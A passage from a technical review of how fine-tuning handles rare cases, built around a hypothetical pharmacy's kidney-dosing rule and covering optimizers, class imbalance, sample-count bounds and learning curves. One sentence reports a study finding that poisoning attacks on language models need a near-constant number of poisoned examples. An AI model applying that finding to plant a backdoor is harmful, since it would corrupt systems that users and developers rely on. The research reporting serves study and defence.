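After fine-tuning, both groups of models almost never broke a rule when they wrote sentences freely. The researchers then gave them the start of a sentence that triggered a rule, such as one about Alice, and left the models to fill in the word that would follow or break it. On these prompts, the models trained on the constant mixture broke the rules more often than the others. Free writing may have hidden this difference because the models could supply their own facts and stay close to familiar sentences, whereas the targeted prompts never appeared in the training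 data.

The researchers then looked for the part of the network that applied the rules. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to bring information from earlier tokens to the position where the model predicts the next one. When the researchers blocked attention in the early layers from that position to the word that triggered the rule, the models broke the rule more often but still produced grammatical completions. In these small models, the form did not depend on the information needed to apply the rule. The pharmacy's double dose could have the same cause.

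The experiment varied when the models saw rule-breaking sentences, not how rare the rule was. Models did about as well after fine-tuning whether the share of rule-breaking sentences stayed at 5% throughout pretraining or rose from 5% to 80%. Heavy early exposure to those sentences had an effect that 200 passes of clean fine-tuning did not remove. A wrong answer after fine-tuning can therefore come from what the model learned earlier, even if the fine-tuning data contain many correct examples.

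### How training algorithms handle rare tokens

The algorithm that updates the parameters can also slow learning on rare outputs. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also divides each change by a running measure of the size of that parameter's recent gradients.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, trained a small version of GPT-2 with both methods and grouped the tokens it had to predict by frequency. Gradient descent on small batches made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam improved on all of them. The researchers explain the difference with a toy problem in which each class $k$ has its own parameter $w_k$, whose ideal value is zero:

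$$w_k^{(t)}=(1-\alpha\pi_k)^t\,w_k^{(0)}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the frequency of the class, $\alpha$ is the step size and $t$ is the number of steps. With $\alpha=1$, the error on a class that makes up 99.7% of the data falls to 0.3% of its initial value in one step, while the error on a class that makes up 0.3% takes 231 steps to halve. A much larger step size would make training unstable for the common class.

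Sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam, moves every parameter by the same amount whatever the size of its gradient, so a class's frequency doesn't affect the size of the step. Kunstner and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple classifier in which each class has its own distinct input. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss on class $k$ falls in proportion to $1/(\pi_k t)$, where $\pi_k$ is the class's frequency and $t$ is training time, so a class that is 332 times rarer takes 332 times as long to reach the same low loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially, at a rate that doesn't depend on $\pi_k$.

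*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) extends this work to a simple model that predicts each word from the one before. It finds that gradient descent gets worse as the vocabulary grows if word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the $k$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/k$.

These results apply only loosely to the pharmacy. Each "class" in this work is a next token, whereas the pharmacy's rare case is a low clearance combined with a halved dose. The token "5" is not rare if 5 ml is the usual dose of other medicines. Kunstner and colleagues also focus on how quickly a model fits its training data, which it can do by memorising. Adam may therefore help the pharmacy's model fit the 30 kidney patients without helping it learn the rule.

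Adam can also make a model underestimate the probability of rare tokens. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, points out that a rare token's logit gets a small downward push on most steps and a large upward push when the token appears. Adam divides each push by a running measure of gradient size. The large upward push is scaled down more because its own gradient has just raised that measure, which then shrinks before the later downward pushes. The pushes therefore balance only when the token's predicted probability is below its true frequency.

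For RMSProp, a simpler relative of Adam, and a token that appears at regular intervals, Kar derives how far below. When the intervals are long, the ratio of the predicted probability $p^*$ to the true frequency $q$ is approximately

$$\frac{p^*}{q}\approx\frac{\kappa}{2(e^{\kappa/2}-1)},\qquad \kappa=N(1-\beta_2)$$

where $N$ is the number of steps between appearances. The setting $\beta_2$, a number between 0 and 1, controls how slowly the running measure forgets old gradients.

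The word "reduced" occurs only in the kidney patients' answers. With batches of 32, it appears in about one batch in 11. With $\beta_2=0.95$, $\kappa$ is about 0.5, and the formula gives the word a probability equal to 87% of its true frequency. With batches of 4, the word appears about once every 84 steps, and the figure drops to about 30%. Raising $\beta_2$ to 0.999 increases it to about 98%.

Real batches don't arrive at regular intervals. In Kar's simulations with random arrivals, the shortfall was much larger than the formula predicts when $\kappa$ was large, but disappeared or slightly reversed when $\kappa$ was between 0.2 and 1. So the 87% is no reason for concern, but the 30% may be too optimistic. In a small language model trained on artificial data with Adam, rare tokens ended up at roughly 7% of their true frequency with $\beta_2=0.95$ and 94% with $\beta_2=0.999$.

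Kar warns that fine-tuning with small batches is more exposed to this effect than pretraining, but leaves open whether the effect is measurable in large language models. The formula also concerns a token's average probability across all contexts, so a model could underuse "reduced" on average and still write it for the right patients.

### What image classifiers add

*Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) analyses a simplified neural network classifier in which each label has its own set of weights in the last layer. As the ratio of common-class to rare-class examples grows, the weights for the rare classes become more alike. Above a finite ratio they become identical, and the classifier can no longer tell one rare class from another. The paper calls this minority collapse.

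Minority collapse is a poor match for the pharmacy's error because it merges rare classes with each other, whereas the pharmacy's model treats a rare case as a common one. A language model also has no set of output weights for "kidney patient" that could merge with another class's weights.

More recent work on image classifiers starts from pretrained models, which is closer to the pharmacy's situation. In *LIFT+*, Shi, Wei and Li (2025) adapted CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, to datasets with a few common classes and many rare ones. Fine-tuning all of its parameters raised accuracy on the common classes but lowered it on the rare ones. Overall accuracy was 71.6% on ImageNet-LT and 46.6% on Places-LT. When they trained only a new final classifier and left the rest of CLIP unchanged, it was 73.6% and 48.4%.

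The training loss already corrected for class frequencies, so imbalance in the loss can't fully explain the drop. Shi and colleagues trace it to the model's internal representations of the images. After full fine-tuning, the representations of rare-class training images were distributed around their class averages differently from those of test images in the same classes. The model had fitted the few training images in a way that did not carry over to new ones.

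Shi and colleagues got the highest accuracy when they trained only about 0.1% to 2% of the parameters. Developers often adapt language models by training a similarly small share, but the experiments used only image classifiers, so it's unclear whether training so few parameters would protect a rare dosing rule.

Light fine-tuning can also preserve gaps left by pretraining. In *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) kept pretrained image models fixed and trained small additions to them. Classes that were rare in both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data had the lowest accuracy. Adjusting the logits for class frequencies largely corrected for the imbalance in the fine-tuning data, but not for the imbalance from pretraining.

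Chen and colleagues conclude that the imbalance from pretraining matters more, but they had no access to the pretraining data and had to estimate its class frequencies from the models' predictions. They also suggest that freezing the pretrained parameters may itself have preserved the imbalance.

If the same holds for language models, light fine-tuning would be most useful to the pharmacy when pretraining has already taught the model to reduce doses for patients with failing kidneys. It would help less with a house rule that appears only in the 30 examples, because the model would have no earlier knowledge of it to preserve.

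## Does the share of a rare class matter, or only the number of examples?

The hypothetical pharmacy can raise its kidney patients' share of the data by deleting ordinary pairs, or raise their number by collecting more data of the same kind. Deleting pairs costs almost nothing, but collecting new ones is expensive.

Theoretical results mostly support collecting more data, as long as the model also trains for longer. The strongest evidence that share matters comes from pretraining experiments in which models had to memorise facts. Outside research on data poisoning, we know of no fine-tuning study that separates the effect of share from the effect of number for a single rare rule. Many experiments can't separate them because they keep the size of the dataset constant, so every added rare example raises both.

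### The information is in the rare cases

Statisticians have studied a version of this question for logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) proves that when one outcome is rare, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_1}$, where $n_1$ is the number of rare outcomes in the data. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) extends this result to nonlinear models.

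By this reasoning, going from 30 to 300 kidney patients would cut the error by a factor of about 3.2, while having ten times as many ordinary patients would barely change it. But both results describe what happens as the number of rare outcomes becomes large, and both assume that the features don't fully determine the outcome. In the pharmacy, the clearance does fully determine the dose, so the results apply only by analogy.

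A formula for classifiers points the same way. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the error on a group $g$ as

$$\text{error}_g\approx \sigma_g^2\,n_g^{-a}+\tau_g^2\,n^{-b}+\delta_g$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group, $n$ is the total number of examples, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. The first term covers what the model can learn only from the group, and the second covers what it can learn from all examples. The group's share isn't a separate variable. If $n_g$ stays the same, extra examples from other groups either reduce the error or leave it unchanged.

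The formula assumes that last property, because it has no term for ordinary examples that pull the model towards the wrong answer, as the pharmacy's do. It is more useful for deciding how to divide a fixed number of examples among groups. Rolf and colleagues show that if the constants are the same for every group, the mix with the lowest average error overrepresents small groups. With $a=1$, each group's best share of the examples is proportional to the square root of its share of the population. The pharmacy would then want about 520 kidney patients among its 10,000 pairs, even if it considered errors on them no worse than other errors.

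### A bound on the number of examples

Wang and colleagues derive a sufficient number of fine-tuning examples by treating fine-tuning as Bayesian updating. In this idealised model, pretraining gives each candidate rule a prior weight. Fine-tuning multiplies each weight by the probability the rule assigns to the training answers, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. In the pharmacy example, the target is the kidney rule, and one rival rule is to give everyone the usual dose.

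| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\epsilon$ | Evidence per example: how much higher the target's log-probability for the correct answer is than that of the hardest rival to rule out, on average | Zero if a rival predicts every answer equally well |
| $B$ | Prior barrier: the logarithm of the strongest rival's prior weight divided by the target's | $B=5$ if pretraining made a rival about 150 times as plausible |
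| $m$ | Prior weight on candidates almost identical to the target, relative to the target's own | Includes a rule that halves the dose below 29.9 |
| $\delta$ | The weight on rivals that the developer will tolerate after fine-tuning | 0.05 |

Let $\Delta_n$ be the log-probability a rival gives to all $n$ training answers minus the target's. On average, $\Delta_n$ is at most $-n\epsilon$. The proof uses the weaker bound $-n\epsilon/4$ to allow for unlucky data. Since no rival starts with more than $e^B$ times the target's weight, the rivals' combined weight relative to the target is at most $e^{B-n\epsilon/4}$.

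Candidates almost identical to the target may fit the data slightly worse than the target does, but together they keep a relative weight of at least $m\,e^{-n\epsilon/8}$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\text{final weight on rivals}\;\le\;\frac{1}{m}\exp\!\left(B-\frac{n\epsilon}{8}\right)$$

The right-hand side is no larger than $\delta$ if

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{8}{\epsilon}\left(B+\log\frac{1}{m\delta}\right)$$

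A higher barrier therefore adds to the number of examples needed, while weaker evidence multiplies it. Wang and colleagues set $B$ to zero if pretraining already favours the target.

### When the share cancels out

The next step is ours, not Wang and colleagues'. Suppose that only a share $p$ of the examples can distinguish the target from a rival, and that each of them provides $k$ nats of evidence on average. Ordinary patients get the usual dose under both rules, so they provide none. The evidence per example is then $\epsilon=pk$. Writing $n_r=pn$ for the number of rare examples turns the condition into

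$$n_r\;\ge\;\frac{8}{k}\left(B+\log\frac{1}{m\delta}\right)$$

The share cancels out, so the number of rare examples needed to satisfy this condition does not depend on it. With $k=0.5$, $m=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, that number is about 85 at $B=0$ and about 165 at $B=5$. At the pharmacy's share of 0.3%, these correspond to about 28,000 and 55,000 pairs in total, respectively.

The value of $k$ depends on the rival rule. A model that gives everyone the usual dose, and assigns a probability of 0.3% to half that dose, loses about 5.8 nats to the correct rule on each kidney patient. The shortcut from the previous section, halving the dose whenever a note contains "Renal patient", is harder to rule out. If one in ten kidney patients' notes lacks the phrase, only that note provides evidence against the shortcut, and $k$ is about 0.58. If every such note contains the phrase, $k$ is zero and no number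 of these notes can rule out the shortcut. Learning the correct rule therefore depends on the number of examples that distinguish it from its closest rival, which can be much smaller than the number of examples in the class.

There is also a sampling condition, which makes sure that the evidence in the actual data is close enough to its average:

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{8M^2}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{\mathcal N}{\eta}$$

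$M$ is the most evidence that one example can provide for or against a rival, $\mathcal N$ is roughly the number of distinguishable rivals, and $\eta$ is the accepted chance of a misleading dataset. This condition contains $\epsilon^2$, so the share doesn't cancel. With $M=1$, $k=0.5$, $\mathcal N=50$ and $\eta=0.05$, a share of 0.3% would require about 74,000 rare examples, and a share of 3% about 7,400. Wang and colleagues' definition also makes $m$ shrink with $\epsilon$, because candidates have to be closer to the target to count as almost identical.

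This dependence on share seems to come from the method of proof, which treats every example as a possible source of noise. That includes ordinary patients, who contribute exactly zero when both rules predict the same answer for them. For a finite list of rival rules that agree with the correct rule on ordinary patients, one can apply the argument to the rare patients alone. The sampling condition then requires about 221 rare examples at any share. That is still more than the 85 or 165 from the other condition, and it would be higher with a larger $M$.

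The bound is also sufficient but not necessary, so fewer rare examples may be enough. With only two candidate rules and exactly 0.5 nats from each rare example, 6 rare examples would bring the rival's weight below 5% at $B=0$, and 16 would at $B=5$. So the argument gives a good reason to expect the share to cancel, but the pharmacy can't use it to determine whether 30 patients are enough.

Real fine-tuning may also fall short of Bayesian updating, which uses all the evidence in the data. Gradient descent may stop before it finds the rule or may never find it, as happened in most of Bruijns and colleagues' runs on the copying task. Wang and colleagues tested a data-selection method based on the bound, but did not test whether the number of examples needed to learn a rule stays constant as their share of the data changes.

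### What the ordinary examples contribute

Ordinary patients can only show when the dose should not be halved. A small regression illustrates this. Every note has a template feature equal to 1 and a cue feature $x$ that is 1 if the clearance is below 30 and 0 otherwise. The target $y$ is 1 for half the dose and 0 for the usual dose. The model predicts $w+vx$, where $w$ is the weight on the template and $v$ is the weight on the cue.

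Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large weights:

$$\sum_i (y_i-w-vx_i)^2+w^2+\lambda v^2$$

The penalty on the cue is $\lambda=100$ and the penalty on the template is 1, which represents a model that picks up the general format of a note more easily than the meaning of one number in it. With $n_r$ kidney patients and $n_o$ ordinary ones, setting the derivatives to zero gives

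$$v=\frac{n_r}{n_r+\lambda+\dfrac{\lambda n_r}{n_o+1}},\qquad w=\frac{\lambda v}{n_o+1}$$

| Kidney patients | Ordinary patients | Share | Template weight | Cue weight | Prediction for a kidney patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0 | 100% | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 2,970 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 9,970 | 0.3% | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 9,700 | 3% | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
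| 300 | 99,700 | 0.3% | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Without ordinary patients, the model associates the halved dose with the template and would halve it for everyone. Ordinary patients share the template but lack the cue, so adding them moves the weight from the template to the cue. With plenty of them, the cue weight is about $n_r/(n_r+\lambda)$, which is 0.23 for 30 kidney patients and 0.75 for 300. If the model halves the dose whenever its prediction exceeds 0.5, it doses kidney patients correctly with 300 examples but not with 30. Deleting 7,000 ordinary pairs makes almost no difference.

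The formula has the same form as one that *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) uses to explain its finding that contrasting clean data can strengthen a conditional behaviour.

The result depends on $\lambda$ staying the same as the dataset grows. Suppose instead that the penalty applies to the average loss, so that $\lambda$ is always 1% of the number of examples. The cue weight is then about $p/(p+0.01)$, where $p$ is the share of kidney patients, so it depends on their share rather than their number. At a share of 0.3%, the weight is 0.23 whether there are 30 kidney patients or 300.

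The length of training determines which version is the better comparison. Stopping gradient descent early works roughly like adding a penalty to the average loss, and the penalty weakens as the number of steps grows. If the pharmacy always makes three passes through its data, ten times as much data means ten times as many steps, and the outcome depends on the number of kidney patients. If it always stops after 939 steps, which is how long its three passes take now, the outcome depends on their share, because the share determines how often the model trains on a kidney patient. A pharmacy that collects more data but keeps the number of steps constant could therefore lose much of the benefit.

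### Evidence that the share can matter

In the regression, even a small share is enough if there are enough rare examples and the model trains for long enough. Pretraining experiments show that this result can fail badly. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) trained language models, mostly from scratch, on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer in varied wording. The researchers then gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it completed the sentence exactly.

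A model with 70 million parameters was trained on 32 billion tokens of text that included 320,000 biographies. When the biographies made up 10% to 20% of the tokens, the model's accuracy was 0.4%, about the same as random guessing. Accuracy was 0.8% at a share of 25%, 7.3% at 30%, 27.5% at 35% and 58.1% at 45%. For a model with 410 million parameters, trained on text that included 1.28 million biographies, accuracy rose from near zero at a share of 30% to about 80% at 40%.

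A larger share also meant more exposures in these runs, so exposures alone might have explained the jump. Gu and colleagues tested this by training the 70-million-parameter model at a share of 20% for sixteen times as long. It saw each biography about 3,000 times, and its accuracy stayed near zero. They also compared three shares while keeping the number of biographies and the number of exposures equal:

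| Share of biographies | Total training tokens | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 64 billion | 0.5% |
| 40% | 32 billion | 39.7% |
| 80% | 16 billion | 87.1% |

The runs differed in how much web text was mixed with the biographies, so they are strong evidence that dilution by other data can prevent learning even when the numbers of examples and exposures stay the same. More training could eventually make up for a moderate drop in share, but it would take a lot of compute. Down to a share of about 40%, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew in proportion to one over the share. Below that, it grew exponentially or faster.

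### The capacity explanation

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by the limited amount of information a model can store. A well-trained model should use its capacity where it lowers the loss most. If a fact appears with frequency $f$ in the whole mixture, using one more bit of capacity on it lowers the loss by $f$. Using that bit on web text instead lowers the loss by $(1-p)$ times the rate at which the web-text loss falls with capacity, where $p$ is now the share of biographies.

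If the loss on web text follows the usual power law, $C+A\,M^{-\alpha}$, where $M$ now stands for the model's capacity and $C$, $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants, the fact is worth storing only when

$$f>(1-p)\,\alpha A\,M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

The biographies all have the same frequency, so they cross this threshold together and accuracy jumps. Longer training doesn't help because it doesn't change the relative value of using capacity for biographies or for web text. A larger model helps because it has already learned the most useful patterns in web text and gains less from using another bit of capacity there.

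The threshold frequency should therefore fall as models grow, in proportion to $M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 biographies of varying frequency and found an exponent of 1.15, compared with a predicted 1.28. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare. They found a similar power law in the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 model families, although they had to use Wikipedia page views to estimate how often each fact occurred in training.

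### Facts and rules

The threshold applies to the frequency of each fact, not to the share of the whole class. Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on data in which biographies made up 20% of the tokens. With all 1.28 million biographies, its accuracy was 0.4%. As one remedy, they kept a random quarter of the biographies and repeated them more often to hold the share at 20%, which raised accuracy over the full set to 23.5%. Keeping 56.25% of the biographies raised it to 39.8%, but with 62.5% it was only 1.2%. At a constant share, adding distinct biographies beyond 56.25% of the set made the model learn less, because each new biography took exposures away from the others.

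The pharmacy's kidney patients all follow one rule, so each new patient adds another example of it. The frequency that matters for learning the rule is therefore the class's share of the data, at least when every example helps to teach it. If each patient were a separate fact to memorise, the result above would be a problem for the pharmacy.

By that measure, 0.3% is not very rare. The 70-million-parameter model began to learn biographies when they made up 30% of its training data, and each person then accounted for about one-millionth of the training tokens. The pharmacy's 30 tokens that carry the dosing rule are about 0.03% of its answer tokens, roughly 300 times the share for each person. The comparison is loose because nobody knows how much capacity the rule takes up compared with a biography.

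Gu and colleagues also trained models on a simple rule, finding the largest of 30 numbers. A model with 70 million parameters reached 60% accuracy when these examples made up less than 0.01% of the training tokens. The model can't have memorised the answers, because there are $10^{60}$ possible lists. There was still a threshold for the examples' share of the training data, but it was far lower than the one for biographies. There were fewer than 3,500 distinct examples, which is small for pretraining but could still be about a hundred times the number of kidney patients in the pharmacy's data.

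A model is also less likely to run short of capacity in fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues cite an estimate that language models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. If this also holds for small trainable additions to a model, an addition with 8 million parameters could store around 16 million bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, memorising all 100,000 answer tokens in the pharmacy's data would take at most about 1.7 million bits. The addition would therefore have enough capacity for the ordinary answers and the rare rule, and even for memorising all 30 patients as exceptions.

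The theory also assumes that the two kinds of data contain separate information. Web text contains no information about an invented person's birthplace, whereas examples of ordinary patients help a model learn when the dose should stay the same. The experiments therefore disprove the general claim that only the number of examples matters, but they are weak evidence that a share of 0.3% would prevent a large model from learning a dosing rule.

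### What fine-tuning experiments add

The closest test in ordinary fine-tuning varied the amounts of whole datasets. *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) trained LLaMA models on mixtures of mathematics, code and general conversation. One experiment kept all the mathematics and code examples and increased the conversation data from 1/256 of the available set to all of it. Mathematics scores hardly changed, although mathematics became a smaller share of the data. Another experiment kept the conversation data constant and varied the other two, and the conversation scores didn't change significantly either.

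Coding was the exception, as its scores fluctuated when the mix changed. Dong and colleagues attribute this to code in the conversation data. They conclude that amount matters more than ratio overall, and suggest that ratio has little effect when the kinds of data are very different but can matter when they overlap. The pharmacy's classes overlap almost completely, since an ordinary note and a kidney patient's note may differ by one number. The study also measured broad abilities rather than one rare rule, so it gives the pharmacy little reassurance about share.

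*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data, in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

A study of information extraction is consistent with the view that the number of examples matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of number from that of share. *Overcoming the Generalization Limits of SLM Finetuning for Shape-Based Extraction* (2025) fine-tuned small language models to extract facts, such as a person's birthplace, from text. A larger training set raised F1 on rare kinds of fact by nearly 10 percentage points. A model trained specifically on the rare kinds did better still, but such training can raise both their number and their share. Even with more data, none of the models could reliably extract aliases, one of the rare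 kinds, from a random set of test documents.

Experiments that rebalance a dataset of constant size can also find no effect. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) cites several in which giving a subgroup a larger allocation improved its results little or not at all. Since a larger allocation raises both the number and the share of the subgroup's examples, these results count against a simple version of either view. The paper proposes that the benefit depends on how strongly the model's internal representations separate the subgroups. If a model represents two groups similarly, examples of one may teach it nearly as much about the other. That explanation can't be complete for the pharmacy, where similar notes need different answers and only the kidney patients' examples show the halved dose.

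Repeating the same rare examples is not equivalent to collecting new ones. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), adding new examples lowered the loss on held-out data in every comparison at the same number of passes. Repeating the same data lowered it only until about the second pass, after which overfitting raised it. When Qwen3-8B was trained on a support task, extra passes also lowered its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 0.73 after two passes to 0.34 after eight. These results concern whole tasks rather than rare classes, and at the same number of passes, more examples also mean more training steps. Still, they suggest that the pharmacy should not expect three passes over 30 patients to teach the model as much as one pass over 90.

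The pharmacy could separate the effect of number from the effect of share by training the model on four datasets, with 30 or 300 kidney patients in a total of 10,000 or 100,000 pairs. Kidney patients have the same share in the datasets with 30 in 10,000 and 300 in 100,000, so comparing those two would show the effect of number. Comparing datasets that have the same number of kidney patients but different totals would show the effect of share. The pharmacy would have to train on each dataset twice, once with the same number of passes for all four and once with the same number of steps, because judging by the regression, this choice could reverse the answer.

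## How many examples does a rare rule need?

A learning curve shows how a model's performance changes as its training data grow. Published curves start to rise at anywhere from fewer than 100 examples to several thousand, depending on the task and the model's earlier training. Most vary the size of the whole dataset, not the number of examples in one rare class. None measures a rule like the pharmacy's, in which a few cases need a different answer from thousands of similar ones. The curves can therefore show what raises or lowers the number of examples needed, but not whether 30 kidney patients are enough.

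### A tone of voice and a rule

A model can learn a style very quickly. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, Marquardt and Brule (2025) trained a small open model, Llama 3.2 1B, to answer general-knowledge questions in a conversational tone. They used 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 9,000 examples and made five passes through each set. They counted an answer as conversational if it scored at least 60 on the Flesch reading-ease scale, which favours short words and sentences.

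With most training settings, 100 examples were enough to make over 90% of the answers to new questions conversational. Going beyond 1,000 added little. Fewer than 100 may be enough, because 100 was the smallest set tested.

All 100 examples demonstrated the tone in nearly every sentence, and training took only about 20 steps. Marquardt and Brule also used a numerical measure of text similarity to check that the answers stayed close in meaning to the expected ones. That measure would probably barely change if an answer gave a dose of 10 ml instead of 5 ml, so the result is evidence about form rather than factual accuracy.

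Learning a rule took far more examples in Friedman, Harnad and Shi's *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026). They trained a small transformer called BabyBERTa from scratch to fill in hidden words. In one experiment, each sentence consisted of three nonsense words followed by the same words with the first two swapped. The test checked, with new words, whether the model assigned a higher probability to the correct order than to an order it had never seen. The other experiment used strings of 16 binary digits, and the rule was that the first digit must be 1.

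| Rule | Four passes | Ten passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First digit is 1 | Better than chance from 400 examples | Better than chance from 200 examples |
| Word order | No learning at 4,000 or fewer | None at 1,000, some at 2,000 |

Repeating examples helped almost as much as adding new ones. The model reached similar scores on word order with 4,000 sentences and ten passes as with 10,000 sentences and four passes, both of which give 40,000 exposures. In the fine-tuning result in the previous section, repeating the data soon led to overfitting. The results probably differ because BabyBERTa's training hides a new random selection of tokens on every pass, so the task changes slightly each time, while in supervised fine-tuning the prompt and answer stay the same.

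These figures don't apply directly to the pharmacy, because BabyBERTa had no pretraining and the counts come from data in which every example followed the rule.

### Where the figure of 1,000 comes from

*Overcoming the Generalization Limits of SLM Finetuning for Shape-Based Extraction* proposes at least 1,000 training examples for each kind of fact a model must extract. It takes the figure from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024), which measured something different.

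Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models from scratch on invented biographies and estimated how many bits of information the models stored. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when training covered each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per parameter when it covered each fact 100 times. So 1,000 is roughly the number of exposures that filled a model to capacity, not the minimum for learning a fact. Models with spare capacity learned almost every fact at 1,000 exposures. Allen-Zhu and Li say the same pattern holds in their later results, which include the runs with 100 exposures.

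The figure is also a count of exposures, not examples. In these experiments, 1,000 exposures could mean one pass over 1,000 differently worded biographies of a person, or 1,000 passes over a single biography. The pharmacy would need 1,000 patients to have 1,000 examples, but it could reach 1,000 exposures with 34 passes over its 30 patients or three passes over 334.

The number of exposures needed also depends on the rest of the data. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies they cared about with seven times as much text about 100 million other invented people. At 100 exposures, this cut the useful information the models stored by a factor of about 20. Even at 1,000 exposures, they stored less than they had at 100 exposures without the extra text. Highly repetitive extra text did no harm. The pharmacy's ordinary answers are repetitive too, so they probably take up little capacity, but they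 still train the model to give the usual dose.

*Overcoming the Generalization Limits* tested the figure on a different task. It fine-tuned BART-base, a 140-million-parameter model, to extract ten kinds of fact about people from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Aliases were the rarest kind, with only 156 in a training set of 12,000 articles, and the models in the previous section could not reliably extract them. BART-base could extract aliases after training on either of two other sets. One added every available article with an alias, for a total of 1,398 aliases. The other had only 3,472 articles but at least 1,000 examples of each kind of fact.

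In that dataset, 156 aliases were too few and 1,001 were enough. The study had no genuine training set with a number in between, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range. The share of articles with an alias also rose, from about 1% to 11% in one set and 29% in the other, so the improvement may not come from the number of aliases alone.

Two other rare kinds of fact, nationality and birth name, went from about 150 examples each in the smallest training set to about 1,300 each in the largest. On test articles with rare facts, F1 averaged over the kinds of fact rose from 59% with 1,200 training articles to 63% with 4,800 and 77% with 12,000. If nationality and birth name kept roughly constant shares of the training set, most of the improvement came after the first 500 or so examples of each.

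### What moves the number

A rule's complexity can affect how many examples it needs. Friedman and colleagues' word-order rule needed about ten times as many examples as their first-digit rule. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a pretrained model.

*OpenAI Privacy Filter* reports F1 scores for XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual text model, fine-tuned to find personal data. With 100 training examples, F1 was 0.888 when the model only had to mark text as personal data or not, but 0.360 when it had to choose among 17 labels, with about six examples for each. The 17-label score rose to 0.868 with 500 examples, or about 30 per label on average, and to 0.910 with 2,000.

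**Variety.** *Overcoming the Generalization Limits* also tried to increase the number of aliases from 156 by turning the articles that contained them into templates and filling these with details of other people. This produced 1,082 aliases in one version and 1,387 in another, but neither version improved average F1 across the kinds of fact. On a hand-corrected test set, the scores were 58% and 60%, compared with 61% without the extra articles. The paper attributes this to inconsistent text and repeated inputs about the same people.

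More data of the same kind can also stop helping long before a model is reliable. *SeaAlert* (2026) trained RoBERTa, another text model, to rate the severity of synthetic maritime distress messages. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, levelled off at about 0.73 to 0.74 after it had used half of the training data.

A model may need no new examples of a class if it can apply what it learned in pretraining. *PolyRoute* (2026) fine-tuned a multilingual model to sort requests, then tested it in a language for which it had no task examples. Its accuracy was 93.8%. With 967 examples in that language, accuracy was 96.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. A simple model with no pretraining, based on short word sequences, needed about 227 examples in that language to reach 77.3%.

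Safety behaviour can require extremely few examples, since a single one can sometimes restore refusals that fine-tuning had weakened. The prior barrier in the previous section's bound is consistent with this.

Larger models seem to help more with rare classes than with style. Marquardt and Brule found that an 8-billion-parameter model learned the conversational tone about as fast as a 1-billion-parameter one. In *Domain-Adapted Pre-trained Language Models for Implicit Information Extraction in Crash Narratives*, Wang, Kovaceva and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models of three sizes on about 3,000 road crash reports. The models had to sort the crashes into seven classes, such as rear-end and head-on.

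| Model size | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion parameters | 87.5% | 0.49 |
| 3 billion | 95.1% | 0.78 |
| 8 billion | 96.1% | 0.85 |

Between the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose by only one percentage point but macro-F1 rose by 0.07, which suggests that much of the improvement was in the smaller classes. Many labels in one of those classes, "unknown", were doubtful, so the macro-F1 scores are less certain than the accuracies.

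Wang and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter model on sets of 200 to 2,000 reports. Below about 400 reports, it did worse than two smaller text classifiers. Near 500, its accuracy rose sharply and overtook theirs. Those 500 reports cover all seven classes, so the result doesn't show how many examples of head-on crashes the model needed. Part of the jump may also have come from the model learning to reply with only a class number.

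### Curves with a scarce class

The curve closest to the pharmacy's numbers comes from one person's inbox. In *Train After You Measure*, Lucca (2026) fixed his hypotheses and test set before fine-tuning two models, with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, to sort emails by type. He trained them on 50 to 587 labelled emails, and the full 587 included only 7 commercial offers and 8 spam messages.

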